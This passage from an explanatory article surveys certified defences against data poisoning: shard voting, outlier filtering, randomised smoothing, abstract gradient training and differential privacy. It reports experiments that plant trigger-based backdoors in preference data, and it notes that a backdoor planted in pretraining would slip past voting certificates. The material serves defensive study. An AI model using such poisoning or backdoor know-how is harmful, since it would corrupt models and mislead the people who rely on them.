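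Ghitu and Wicker report much higher validity, 93–99% against nine changes, when they certify a batch of 100 prompts together. These figures apply only if the attacker must spread one budget over the whole batch. Someone who wants to change a single answer can use the whole budget on that answer, so the lower figures in the table apply to targeted poisoning.

Voting also reduced the success of actual attacks. The researchers poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack that worked best against a single model had a success rate of 48.9%, which fell to 5.7% with voting across 20 shards. The success rate fell in all 24 comparisons. No certificate covers an attack of this size, because the poison reaches every shard. Part of the fall may be due to lighter training, since each of the 20 models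 trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000.

The four-billion-parameter Qwen model seems to be the largest language model with a published certificate of this kind, and its budget is nine changes. The largest budget for any language model seems to be 249 changes, in the tool experiment.

Both results cover post-training only. Every model in the vote starts from the same pretrained model, so all 500 copies could inherit a backdoor planted during pretraining. They would then vote unanimously for the attacker's output, which would receive the strongest certificate available.

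### Guarantees without a vote

Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published an earlier certified defence in 2017. It removes outliers from the training data, then puts an upper bound on the average loss that any remaining poison could cause. As Levine and Feizi point out, the guarantee covers overall accuracy on test data that resemble the clean training data, not the result for any particular input. Background error may also weaken this defence, because a filter that has to keep clumsy, garbled and unusual pages must accept a wide range of text, which leaves more room for poison.

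Randomised smoothing deliberately adds random error. In a version by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, the learner in principle trains many models, each on a copy of the data with randomly flipped labels, and takes their consensus prediction. The copies already contain so many flipped labels that a few more from an attacker make little difference, so the consensus is guaranteed not to change if the attacker flips no more than a certain number. For linear classifiers, the researchers could calculate the consensus without training all the models.

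This method lowers accuracy, however. Levine and Feizi report that it classified fewer than 60% of clean MNIST pictures correctly and couldn't certify most pictures against even 200 flipped labels. Another version adds noise to the pictures, but on a set of 13,007 digits its largest certificate covered a total distortion of two pixels. Neither version would protect against a few hundred new documents. The guarantee comes from the consensus over many noisy copies, so it doesn't imply that a web corpus is protected by its accidental errors.

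Certified gradient-based training keeps the original data and trains a single model. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) track a range for each parameter, containing every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed attack. At each update, they calculate how far the worst set of n poisoned examples could push each parameter, then widen its range accordingly. An answer has a certificate if every model with parameters in the final ranges would give it.

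The ranges quickly become too wide because the method assumes that an attacker can achieve the worst case for every parameter at once, although the worst examples for one parameter are rarely the worst for another. Sosnin and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-parameter model, 128 training points and one changed label. The method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15. The method's ranges also widen as models grow and training continues.

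The extra training time is usually modest. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that each update took between 1.3 and 2.1 times as long as usual in three of four tests, and almost ten times as long in the fourth. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues obtained certificates in seconds, while a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. In their largest experiments, they retrained only the final layers of small image networks. They also found that certificates were weakest for inputs near the boundary between two classes, so mislabelled data that blur the boundary would probably weaken them further.

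Differential privacy, designed to protect personal data, is the remaining approach. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one document, and any set of outcomes O,

P(M(A) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in O) + δ.

Here ε measures how much one document can affect the outcome, not the share of contaminated data, and δ allows for a small chance of failure. If δ is zero, changing one document can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing k documents can multiply it by at most e^(kε), which follows from applying the rule k times and is known as group privacy. This limit covers outcomes such as a model that responds to a backdoor trigger, whatever the changed documents contain.

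The guarantee weakens very quickly as k, the number of changed documents, grows. With ε = 1, ten changed documents could make a bad outcome up to 22,000 times as likely. For 250 documents the factor is about 10^108, which is too large to offer any protection. To ensure that 250 planted documents could no more than double the chance of any outcome, a developer would need an ε of about 0.0028. Under a limit that strict, 250 genuine documents about an obscure drug couldn't more than double the chance that the model answers a question about it correctly.
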